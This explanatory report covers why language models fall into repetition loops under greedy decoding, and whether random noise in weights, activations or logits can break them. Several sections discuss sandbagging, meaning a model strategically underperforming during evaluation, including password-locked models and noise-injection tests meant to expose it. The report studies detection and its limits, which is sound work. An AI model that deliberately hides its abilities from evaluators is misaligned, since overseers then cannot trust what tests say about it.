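# Random noise as a way out of repetition loops in language models that are not hiding anything

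## What is a repetition loop, and what does it mean to add noise to an honest model?

A language model is in a repetition loop when it produces the same text many times without getting closer to an answer. Loops are most common when the software that runs the model always picks the most likely next word. Random noise, added to the model's parameters, internal states or output scores, can change which word is most likely, so in principle it can break the loop. This matters for AI safety because some researchers use noise to look for models that hide their abilities, and a model that was merely stuck could look much the same.

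### A response that never gets past a sorted pair

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) reprint one such loop at length in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* It comes from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The model was working on problem I-7 of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. In the problem, the twelve letters A to L are randomly split into six pairs. Each pair is put in alphabetical order to make a two-letter word, and the six words are listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G.

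The response begins by paraphrasing the problem and giving the correct formula for the number of ways to pair the letters, 12!/(2⁶ × 6!), which equals 10,395. It then turns to how the words are formed and repeats several times that a word is just its two letters in alphabetical order. Next it restates the goal of the problem several times. Finally, it takes up the pairs that include G and returns to the alphabetical order of the two letters. The sentences vary a little at first, but eventually the response repeats little except the statement that "the word is the same as the pair sorted", and it never gets out of this loop.

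The response needed an observation such as that no pair can consist of two letters from H to L, because its word would come after any word with a G in it. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and ran the same model from that point five more times, and all five continuations looped. The researchers attribute such loops to errors in what the model learned during training.

### How a model picks the next token

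A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol, and the model has a fixed vocabulary *V* of them. At each step the model takes in the whole text so far, prompt included, and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities. If *l*(*v*) is the logit of token *v*, then

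$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(l(v)/T)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(l(u)/T)}$$

where *T* is the temperature. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the next step begins.

In a made-up vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities at *T* = 1 are about 70%, 26% and 4%. At *T* = 0.5, the most likely token gets 88% and the least likely almost nothing. At *T* = 2, the split is 55%, 33% and 12%. A higher temperature never changes the order of the tokens, but it makes the unlikely ones more likely. Many systems also exclude some tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than *p*.

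As *T* approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so "temperature 0" is by convention another name for greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token. In theory, the same prompt then gives the same response every time, but in practice it may not. Pipis and colleagues had QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs were used to train OpenThinker3, continue the G problem greedily five times from the same text and got two different continuations. Because a response can change without added noise, anyone who wants to attribute a change to noise should first rerun the model without it.

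Greedy decoding does not by itself explain a loop. Each repetition makes the input longer, so the loop continues only if the same tokens remain the most likely as the input changes.

A loop might run forever, so evaluators set a token limit, a maximum length for each response. Pipis and colleagues set theirs at 30,000 tokens for reasoning models. A response that reaches the limit before stating an answer usually counts as wrong, even if the model could have solved the problem with the tokens it spent repeating itself.

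### When repetition counts as a loop

To count loops across thousands of responses, researchers need a rule that a program can apply. Pipis and colleagues mark a response as looping if some 30-token sequence appears in it at least 20 times. For ordinary instruction-following models, which write shorter responses, they lower the count to 10. The loop rate is the share of responses that meet the rule.

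How much the exact numbers matter depends on the model. These are loop rates at temperature 0 on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, as Pipis and colleagues measured them under four versions of the rule:

| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 30 tokens, 60 times | 10 tokens, 20 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% | 80% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% | 47% | 64% |
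| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% | 59% | 84% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% | 16% | 49% |

The loosest rule flags half of QwQ-32B's responses as loops, which is too many. When Pipis and colleagues read responses that only this rule had caught, nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that keeps using the same algebraic expression. The strict rule avoids these false alarms but has a drawback.

A program that searches for 20 identical copies of a passage misses long cycles, because a 2,000-token passage cannot occur 20 times within a limit of 30,000 tokens. A more serious gap is that it misses reasoning that goes in circles in new words, which a person would still call a loop. On another 2025 AIME problem, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B ran into a contradiction, started over, made the same mistake and hit the same contradiction, and then did so five more times.

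Such circling may also be how many word-for-word loops begin. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's internal state over each sentence of a looping response and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. The sentences were already cycling through the same few clusters before any of them repeated word for word, so a rule that looks for repeated text dates the start of a loop too late. Duan and colleagues also distinguish "statement loops", where sentences recur, from "numerical loops", where a calculation runs into a repeating string of digits. To provoke both, they built a set of 700 problems, including long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025, looped on about 5% of these problems in their thinking modes, nearly always numerically, and on none of the AIME 2025 problems.

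*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) uses a stricter definition, reserving the label "persistent looping" for responses that fall into recurring text and also reach the token limit. The recurring text may contain small substitutions, but endless reconsideration without recurring text gets a separate label. The difference between the definitions matters when noise is added. Suppose a response repeats a sentence 25 times, then stops repeating and finishes with a correct answer before the token limit. Pipis and colleagues' rule counts it as looping, but the stricter definition does not. To count escapes from loops, an experimenter needs both measures, or at least a record of where the repetition stopped.

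### Three places to put the noise

Weight noise goes into the model's parameters, the learned numbers that fix how it turns input into output. If θ is the list of all parameters, the noised model uses

$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

which means that every parameter gets its own random number from a bell curve centred on zero, and σ sets how large these numbers tend to be. The experimenter draws ε once and keeps it for the whole evaluation. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, raise σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with a new draw at each step, and test every noised copy under the same conditions. They stop at 0.01 because beyond it the models they tried became incoherent. For some of their experiments they put the noise into small add-on matrices attached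 to the model's linear layers (LoRA adapters), which runs faster than changing every parameter directly.

A noised copy is as deterministic as the original under greedy decoding. It is a slightly different model, with the same small deviations at every token. It may finish a problem on which the original loops, or may just as well loop on one that the original solves.

Activation noise leaves the parameters alone and disturbs the numbers that pass through the model while it runs. Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan (2026), in *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation*, used it to get more varied stories for Arabic reading tests. In one of their versions the internal state *h* at layer *l* and step *t* becomes

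$$\tilde{h}_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l)} + \varepsilon_t^{(l)}, \qquad \varepsilon_t^{(l)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma(t)^2 I)$$

with a fresh draw for each new token. They do not disturb the model's processing of the prompt, so that the instructions stay intact. Because internal states are much larger in some models than in others, they set the starting strength at 0.175 times the typical size of each model's own states, and they let it fade to zero as the story proceeds. Other versions put the noise into the representation of the latest token or into the output of the attention layers, where the model combines information from earlier tokens.

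Experimenters usually draw new noise at each step, but they can also draw one vector and add it at every step. Some experiments involve no generation at all. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) perturbs the activations for particular sentences in a prompt and takes the answer from the highest logit. A model that generates no text cannot loop, so such results are not direct evidence about whether noise helps a model escape a loop.

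Logit noise comes last in the chain of computation. It changes only the output scores:

$$\tilde{l}_t(v) = l_t(v) + \sigma\varepsilon_t(v), \qquad \varepsilon_t(v) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The effect of this noise depends on how often it is drawn. If the experimenter draws one number per vocabulary token and keeps it, some tokens get a fixed bonus and others a fixed penalty throughout the response. If the experimenter draws new numbers at each step, a token that narrowly missed being chosen at one step may be chosen at the next, and the procedure closely resembles ordinary sampling. In both versions, the noise does not affect the model's internal computation at the current step, and it affects later steps only through the tokens that end up in the text. Khalid and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to temperature, top-k and top-p.

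### Honest models, sandbagging and under-elicitation

Here, an "honest" model is one that nobody has told or trained to hide an ability, and that shows no sign of hiding one. It can still be wrong or make things up. The definition is weak because a model that hides its abilities well may also show no sign of doing so.

The opposite of honesty in this sense is sandbagging, which Tice and colleagues define as strategic underperformance during evaluation. The model must show meaningfully less ability than it has, and either the developers or the model itself must have caused this deliberately. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and explicitly excludes ordinary failure and refusals on safety grounds. In experiments, the developer usually causes the underperformance,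 for example by prompting the model to answer badly or by training it to be "password-locked", so that it performs well only when the prompt contains a certain string.

Under-elicitation produces the same low score without any strategy on the model's part. Elicitation means getting a trained model to show what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods such as better prompts, access to tools and choosing the best of several attempts. According to the institute, research has found gains from such methods comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute. An evaluator can therefore miss a large part of a model's ability just by using a poor prompt, an awkward answer format, an unsuitable decoding method or too low a token limit.

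This report covers loops that occur under greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues found an especially clear example in Phi-4-reasoning, which often worked out the answer, began to present it, and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" indefinitely.

### Why a score that rises under noise needs an innocent explanation

Tice and colleagues proposed noise as a test for sandbagging. Their reasoning is that hiding an ability depends on some mechanism inside the model, and that random damage may disable this mechanism before it ruins the ability. They measure the effect with an improvement ratio,

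$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

where *b* is the score without noise and *m* the best score under any noise setting. A ratio well above 1 counts as a sign of sandbagging. Since *m* is the best of some 500 noised copies (five trials, each with about a hundred strengths), luck alone will often push the ratio slightly above 1, so the argument is about substantial gains.

Tice and colleagues base the test on the stated premise that, apart from very rare cases, noise should never substantially improve a model that is "exhibiting its true capabilities". That may well be correct, but the test can still go wrong, because a model in a loop is not exhibiting its true capabilities either. If noise breaks the loop and the model gives the answer, the score rises even though the model was hiding nothing. Before concluding from a higher score that a model was sandbagging, an evaluator has to rule out everything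 else that could have held the score down.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build models that hid abilities and another team try to identify them. After the game, they tried weight noise and found that it did not reliably separate sandbagging from benign under-elicitation. They expect that telling the two apart would also be a significant challenge in a real audit.

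Loops can explain only some of the innocent cases. A model that answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter cannot repeat itself, and many of the benchmarks Tice and colleagues used are of this kind. A loop is possible when the model has to write out its reasoning, as in their tests on grade-school mathematics.

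## Why does a model that has repeated itself once keep doing so?

A language model keeps repeating a passage mainly because each copy in the text makes another more likely. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) observed this feedback in GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It occurred with the vast majority of phrases they tried, long or short, and even with randomly sampled ones.

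### Each copy makes the next one likelier

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model, about the size of GPT-2 Large, on Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words from Wikipedia. They repeated a sentence 100 times themselves rather than waiting for the model to loop, then fed the text to the model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

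One example is the sentence "I love oranges." After "I love", the model gives "oranges" a certain probability. After "I love oranges. I love", the last two words are the same, but "oranges" has already followed them once. If "oranges" is more likely the second time, the earlier text must be the reason.

For a sentence of *L* tokens, the average token probability in the *n*-th copy is

$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p(x_{n,l} \mid \text{all earlier copies}, x_{n,1}, \dots, x_{n,l-1})$$

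where $x_{n,l}$ is the *l*-th token of that copy. Xu and colleagues also recorded how many tokens had become more likely than in the first occurrence, and how many of those were now the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. This last number, the winner rate, bears directly on greedy decoding. If every token of the sentence is a winner, greedy decoding writes the sentence again.

The test used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 nonsense strings of random tokens. After one earlier occurrence, more than 90% of the tokens in each set became more likely. All three measures kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. The effect appeared even with nonsense, so it does not depend on the sentence being sensible or well written.

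However, sentences that started out more probable rose in probability faster and further as they were repeated. When Xu and colleagues divided the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the likelier groups reached higher winner rates. This helps explain why greedy decoding gets into loops so easily. It tends to write likely sentences, and their probability rises most when they are already in the text. After the model writes such a sentence a second time, a third copy is even more likely. In one example, the model was continuing an article about a lunar crater and kept writing the same sentence about the crater's location, and the probability of the word "located" rose almost every time.

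Human writers rarely do this, and only 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the one before. In the model's 100-token greedy continuations, 14.5% of sentences were duplicates. That figure comes from an older model trained only to continue text, so it is not an estimate of how often current assistants loop. Xu and colleagues left open why a model would learn to repeat sentences when its training text rarely repeats them.

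### Why the previous word is not enough

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) gave an earlier explanation that does not involve memory of previous copies. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* treats text as a first-order Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. A table *B* describes the chain, with each entry $B_{ij}$ giving the probability that word *j* follows word *i*.

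In a chain like this, greedy decoding must loop unless it reaches the end-of-text marker. Each word has a single most likely successor and the vocabulary is finite, so some word eventually comes up again, and the same words follow it as before. If "but" leads to "I", "I" to "like", "like" to "it" and "it" back to "but", the text repeats those four words forever.

Fu and colleagues express the tendency to loop as an average repetition probability,

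$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

Here *n* is the number of words, and $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, tr, adds up the probabilities of returning to the starting word. The exponent is 2*k* because the chain must go round a *k*-step loop twice to produce a repetition. The terms get smaller as more words can follow each word. Under greedy decoding $\zeta n$ equals 1, so the terms do not shrink and *R* can be infinite.

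Fu and colleagues concluded from an upper bound on *R* that language itself causes repetition, because it contains "high-inflow" words, which are predicted to follow many other words. The text keeps returning to these words and can then repeat what came after them before.

The account's weakness is that a Markov chain has no feedback. In the chain, "oranges" is as likely after the second "love" as after the first, and the hundredth copy of a sentence is no more likely than the second. Xu and colleagues object that real models do use distant context, and their measurements support this. Fu and colleagues extended their result to models whose table changes at every step, but they assumed that the changes are small, independent and zero on average. Self-reinforcement always favours the repeated words, so the extension does not seem to cover it.

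A more recent experiment suggests that short-range loops do exist but explain little about longer texts. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens. At each step the model saw only the last two tokens, and the program took the most likely next one. In eight of the models, between a third and all of the runs ended in a single token repeating forever. When the model could see the last 16 tokens, such endings disappeared in four of six models. The repeated tokens were also not the ones that the inflow theory predicts. The typical one ranked below the middle for inflow when compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency.

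### Models learn to copy from ordinary repetition

Human writers rarely repeat a whole sentence, but they often repeat words and phrases. For example, a Wikipedia passage on generals' uniforms describes the rows of buttons for one rank and then for another in nearly the same words. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue that models learn from such harmless repetitions to copy earlier text, and then copy too much.

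They first sorted the texts in each of five training datasets by repetitiveness, split each dataset into six parts of equal length, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. The models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, amplifying the repetition more than tenfold. This is only a correlation, because repetitive texts may differ from others in other ways.

Their next experiment is stronger evidence. While training GPT-2 on the complete datasets, Li and colleagues hid 60% of the repeated sequences from the model's attention layers. The model then had less opportunity to learn that looking up an earlier use of a phrase helps to predict the next word. For comparison, they trained models with the same number of randomly chosen tokens hidden. The table gives the share of two-token sequences that were repeats in text written with greedy decoding, and in human text:

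| Text | Wikitext-103 | FreeLaw | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, ordinary training | 47% | 52% | 74% |
| Model, random tokens hidden | 38% | 39% | 63% |
| Model, repeated tokens hidden | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Human | 4% | 3% | 5% |

Hiding repeated tokens helped far more than hiding random ones, which helped a little. This is good evidence that learning from repetition is a cause of loops, at least in GPT-2. Li and colleagues report that the treated model still repeated a few phrases but did not fall into endless loops, so they regard self-reinforcement as a by-product of learning from repetition.

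The treatment made the model worse at predicting real text, raising its perplexity on Wikitext-103 from 22 to 28. So copying is useful, which may be why models learn it. When Li and colleagues hid earlier mentions of a word from an ordinary GPT-2, the model became noticeably worse at predicting words tied to the subject of the text, but not at predicting repeated grammatical words such as articles and conjunctions.

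Further training can change how often a model repeats itself. Without it, 48% of the two-token sequences written by Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, were repeats. The figure fell to 15% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, and rose to 54% after training on a more repetitive instruction set made from Wikitext-103. The two sets differ in many ways besides repetition, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with hidden tokens.

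The training text is probably not the whole explanation either. In Vera Zúñiga's test, 43% of runs with Pythia-160M ended in a token that followed itself, against 5% with GPT-Neo-125M. The two models are about the same size and learned from the same collection of text, the Pile. Larger GPT-Neo models often reached a line break, as the Pythia models did, but then moved on to something else. Something other than the text and the model's size must explain the difference, and Vera Zúñiga does not claim to know what. The comparison cannot refute Li and colleagues, because it changes nothing in training and uses only two tokens of context.

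### The parts of the model that copy

Induction heads are attention heads (units that look up earlier tokens) that specialise in continuing patterns. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a text that contains "the cat sat on the mat" and then "The cat". An induction head matches the second "cat" with the first, looks at the token that followed the first, and makes "sat" more likely. In a loop, each repetition adds another match with the same continuation.

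The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 theory by Wang and colleagues called "induction head toxicity". According to this theory, a loop takes hold when induction heads contribute so much to the logits that they suppress other heads' contributions.

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, studied neurons, the much more numerous units in the layers between the attention steps. They collected 1,000 looping texts generated by each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. For every neuron, they compared the average activation in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with that in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons were much more active after the repetition began, and the most affected became more active as the loop went on.

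Hiraoka and Inui tested whether these neurons cause repetition by setting their activations to zero from the point where the loop began, using 100 new looping texts per model. The number of texts that looped fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and the text stayed grammatical. Switching off random neurons reduced looping much less. The repetition neurons therefore contribute to loops, but most of the loops still occurred without them.

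Hiraoka and Inui also ran the opposite experiment, on texts that did not loop. From the 51st token onward, they added 1.0 to the activation of each repetition neuron, and many of the texts began to repeat. In a text about kitchen sink drains, the model finished its current sentence, then copied sentences it had written before the intervention. The added activation therefore seems to have triggered copying in general.

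Adding 1.0 to randomly chosen neurons also produced many loops, though fewer. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that unstable internal states can contribute to repetition. Disturbing a model at random can therefore start loops, which is a risk when using noise to end them. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Hiraoka and Inui pushed every chosen neuron up, whereas noise pushes some up and others down.

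Induction heads and repetition neurons may work together. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, switched off both in Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to learn from ten examples in the prompt to tell patterned strings such as "XHXH" from random ones. Removing one induction head made little difference, but removing three or more, out of the model's 1,024 heads, cut its recognition of patterned letter strings by about 75%, and removing more led to broken output. The task also depended heavily on repetition neurons in the last layers. Doan and colleagues hypothesize that the heads detect the pattern and then activate the neurons.

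Switching off the repetition neurons in the middle layers worked better. It reduced repetition in generated text and did only modest harm to pattern recognition. So it is possible to weaken loops without destroying the useful ability to copy, but this requires a well-chosen target, and random weight noise is untargeted.

### Loops that look alike can work differently

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, got Pythia models to produce identical loops in two ways. For the natural loops, they gave the model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue greedily. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, 82% of the continuations repeated. For the induced loops, they took each repeated passage and gave the model only two copies of it. The model kept repeating the passage, so each pair of prompts led to the same repeated text.

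In the natural loops, the repeated tokens were already very likely in the first cycle, but in the induced loops their probability started much lower and rose steeply around the second cycle. After several cycles of either kind of loop, the model gave nearly all the probability to the next token of the loop.

Mahaut and Franzon then estimated whether each attention head favoured the token that would continue the loop or the most likely token that would break it. In the natural loops, nearly all heads slightly favoured continuing the loop, and none clearly favoured breaking it. In the induced loops, most heads had almost no effect, a few strongly favoured continuing, and a growing number favoured breaking the loop. Two heads were important in both cases, but in the natural loops they reached full strength only at the second cycle. Perhaps a natural loop begins for other reasons, and the copying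 heads start to contribute once the text contains two copies.

When Mahaut and Franzon replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling, induced loops mostly continued with the same words, even when *p* was high. In natural loops, the wording often changed, but the model still repeated itself. Sampling was much less effective against both kinds of loop when the prompt already contained several cycles.

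These results come mainly from one model of modest size. The two kinds of loop looked more alike in the 70-million-parameter Pythia, and the researchers had to reduce numerical precision for the 6.9-billion-parameter version, so its results are less certain. Still, the findings show that the same repeated text can come from different processes inside a model.

### What this means for noise

None of these experiments added random noise to a looping model, so any conclusions about noise are inferences. The most direct is that a loop should be easier to leave early than late. Under greedy decoding, the model leaves the loop only if another token's logit exceeds that of the token that continues it. At temperature 1, the gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the looping token has a probability of 60% and the next most likely token has 30%, the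 gap is about 0.7. If self-reinforcement has changed those probabilities to 99% and 0.5%, the gap is about 5.3, and noise of the same strength is far less likely to close it.

Some parts of a loop may be easier to break than others, since changing a single token can be enough to send the text elsewhere. But the old copies remain in the context, so the model may fall back into the loop a sentence later. Noise that is present from the start has an advantage because it can lead the model to write something else before copies accumulate. In reasoning models, looping may start even before the first visible copy, as Duan and colleagues found that internal states cycled before the words did.

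Whether noise ends a loop probably also depends on how many heads sustain it. If the loop relies on a few copying heads, noise that happens to weaken them might be enough. But when many heads each contribute a little, weakening some leaves the rest intact, and the model may switch to another loop, as happened with the natural loops under top-p sampling. The same noise setting could therefore end the loop in one response but not in another.

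## Why do reasoning models get stuck in their own chains of thought?

Reasoning models seem to get stuck mainly when they have not learned the next useful step well and can easily go back over earlier ones. Each repetition then makes another more likely, so the loop is hard to leave. Pipis and colleagues, who tested public models and trained small ones of their own, give the fullest account of how such loops begin. Studies from 2026 support much of this account but also describe loops that it does not obviously explain.

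### Which models loop, and on which problems

Pipis and colleagues gave nine reasoning models the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 and generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. Most of the models are products of distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the text of a stronger "teacher". These are the loop rates at temperature 0 under their standard rule (30 tokens, 20 times):

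| Model | Teacher | Loop rate |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | (itself the OpenThinker3 teacher) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | OpenAI o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | OpenAI o3-mini, then light reinforcement learning | 45% |

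Greedy responses to the same problem are often identical, so these figures rest on little more than 60 independent cases per model. The pattern also held on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions, where smaller models looped more than larger ones and students looped more than their teacher.

Pipis and colleagues base their explanation mainly on the finding that OpenThinker3 models loop more often than their teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so they conclude that a key cause of loops is "errors in learning", meaning differences between the probabilities a model has learned and those of the text it learned from. The students are also much smaller than the teacher, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of distillation and size. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because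 R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is as large as QwQ-32B and loops about nine times as often.

Reasoning models also tend to loop more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems in each exam by how often the model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the five hardest with the five easiest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. Pipis and colleagues tentatively link this to the models' tendency to loop after finding the answer, since they find it more often when the problem is easy.

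The instruction-following versions of Qwen and Phi-4 rarely loop on the same problems. One plausible reason is that reasoning models learn from text full of restatements, second thoughts and fresh starts. These habits are often useful, but they also let the model keep generating text when it is not making progress.

### When a hard step loses to an easy one

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher usually takes the next logical step but sometimes restates a known fact. Restating is easy for a weak student to imitate, but the student may be unable to tell which next step fits, because that step is different in every proof.

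Proposition 3.1 in Pipis and colleagues' paper makes this precise. There are *n* kinds of situation, all equally common. In situation *i*, the training text takes the useful step $a_i$ with probability 1 − *p* and the easy step $a_0$ with probability *p*. The student cannot tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$ in all of them. Standard training minimises the average loss

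$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

and the minimum is at

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The student does best by matching how often each step occurs overall. The easy step is the same in every situation, so it keeps its full probability, while the probability of a useful step is split among the different useful steps.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the teacher takes the right step 70% of the time. The student gives each of the five useful steps a probability of 0.14 and the easy step 0.30. Greedy decoding therefore takes the right step with the teacher's probabilities but the easy step with the student's. If the easy step leads back to the same decision, the probabilities are unchanged and the student takes it again. At this value of *p*, three indistinguishable useful steps are enough for greedy decoding to choose the easy step, since each gets a probability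 of only 0.23.

Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, although the model need not have any attitude to risk. The student's probability for the easy step is exactly right. Its only error is that it cannot match each useful step to the place where it belongs.

To see whether real training produces such loops, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to find its way through a star-shaped graph. A start point leads to a junction, and five separate paths, each four steps long, lead away from the junction. One path ends at the goal. The prompt lists all the connections, the start and the goal, using random numbers as labels.

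Choosing a path at the junction is the hard step, because everywhere else only one connection leads onward and the model can look it up. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed in 2024 that transformers with standard training fail to learn which path to take in such a graph and give every path about the same probability.

The model had about 85 million parameters and was trained on two million walks. As in the worked example, the walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The trained model behaved much as the proposition suggests. Under greedy decoding, it often went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5% of the tests, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%.

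When the paths were only two steps long, the same kind of model learned the right choice at the junction and did not loop. Pipis and colleagues then tested smaller models on a version of this easier task with more possible labels. Under greedy decoding, the full 12-layer model never went back from the junction to the start, while a two-layer model did so about 10 times per test and a one-layer model about 53 times. This is good evidence that too little capacity can cause loops, because the training was otherwise the same.

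The smallest models also gave the jump back to the start more than its correct probability of 0.3, which the proposition does not predict. The single-layer model gave it 0.53 on average. Pipis and colleagues suspect that models with too little capacity learn simple, common actions too strongly. They also reproduced self-reinforcement, whose origin Xu and colleagues had left open, by making one in every thousand training walks a pure loop.

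These results come from a corrected version of the paper. A reader found that the original training code mishandled padding (filler tokens), so Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models. This changed some details but not the main conclusions.

### When the same mistake comes back

A model can also loop without avoiding a hard step, if it moves forward, fails, starts over and makes the same mistake again. Pipis and colleagues studied this with the same graph but different training walks. At the junction, each walk followed one of the five paths, chosen at random, to its end. If the goal was not there, the walk went back to the start and again followed a random path.

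This task isn't hard to learn, since the correct probability for every path is 0.2. The trained model came close, but its small errors tended to favour the same paths at each visit. Greedy decoding turned these slight preferences into loops. The model visited its most frequent path almost 12 times on average, and reached the goal in 44% of tests.

The model may get stuck partly because it copies its own earlier choices, but its preferences also seem to come partly from what it has learned. Pipis and colleagues compared the model's top two predictions on consecutive visits to the junction. The top prediction stayed the same in 80% of cases, and the second in 60%. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so copying an earlier choice cannot fully explain why the second prediction persists.

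Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks: they subtracted 0.1 from the probability of every path already tried and divided the amount removed among the untried paths. After training on these walks, the model never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

Hard steps and recurring mistakes can also combine to cause loops. In a version with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Suppose the model cannot tell the paths apart until it has tried one and found it wrong. It can then learn to give a wrong path that has already appeared a probability of 0.125, which leaves 0.875 for the other nine, or about 0.097 each. The path that has just failed is now the most likely choice, so greedy decoding takes it again. This explanation is possible but unproven. The trained model did loop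 heavily, and it reached the goal in only 15% of the tests.

The contradiction that OpenThinker3-1.5B kept reaching on problem I-5 of AIME 2025 looks similar. The problem is about eight-digit numbers that are divisible by 22 and use each digit from 1 to 8 once. The model correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must those in the even positions. It then set aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which is not allowed.

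The model noted the contradiction but went back to the divisibility rule, which it had applied correctly, instead of the step that had caused the contradiction. It left this loop only by making a different mistake. Later, it needed to count the sets of three remaining digits that add up to 17. It found all three sets, then kept rechecking them without moving on.

A theoretical result helps explain why going back to the wrong place wastes so many attempts. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) treats reasoning as a series of attempts at a solution with *n* steps. After each failed attempt, the model marks one step as wrong and becomes less likely to repeat it. If the marks always fall in the second half of the solution, the chance of getting the first step right can stay the same for 2^(*n*/2) attempts, which is 1,024 attempts for a 20-step solution. If the model marks the earliest wrong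 step often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows much more slowly with *n*. The result concerns sampled attempts, but greedy decoding would do even worse, because it picks the same first step every time if the probabilities don't change.

### What happens when the teacher takes over

If the student's learning errors cause the loop, a better model should escape it when continuing from the same text. Pipis and colleagues tested this by cutting the student's response at three points and having QwQ-32B continue greedily five times from each point.

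On problem I-7, about the pairs of letters, the teacher took over just before the student's final loop, and none of its continuations looped. They came in two versions, one that reached the correct answer and one that missed a case. On I-5, the teacher and the student each continued from the point where the student first met the contradiction. The teacher found the mistake at once in all five continuations and eventually solved the problem. The student repeated the mistake two or three more times before correcting it, and later got stuck.

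The third cut was inside the student's final loop on I-5, and here the teacher got stuck every time as well.

Pipis and colleagues also sampled 50 continuations from each model at each point and had GPT-5 judge whether they made progress. Progress meant stating a key insight on I-7, correcting the mistake at the first I-5 point, and finishing the count at the second.

| Where the continuation begins | Student, *T* = 0.7 | Teacher, *T* = 0.7 | Student, *T* = 1 | Teacher, *T* = 1 |
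|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-7, before the final loop | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
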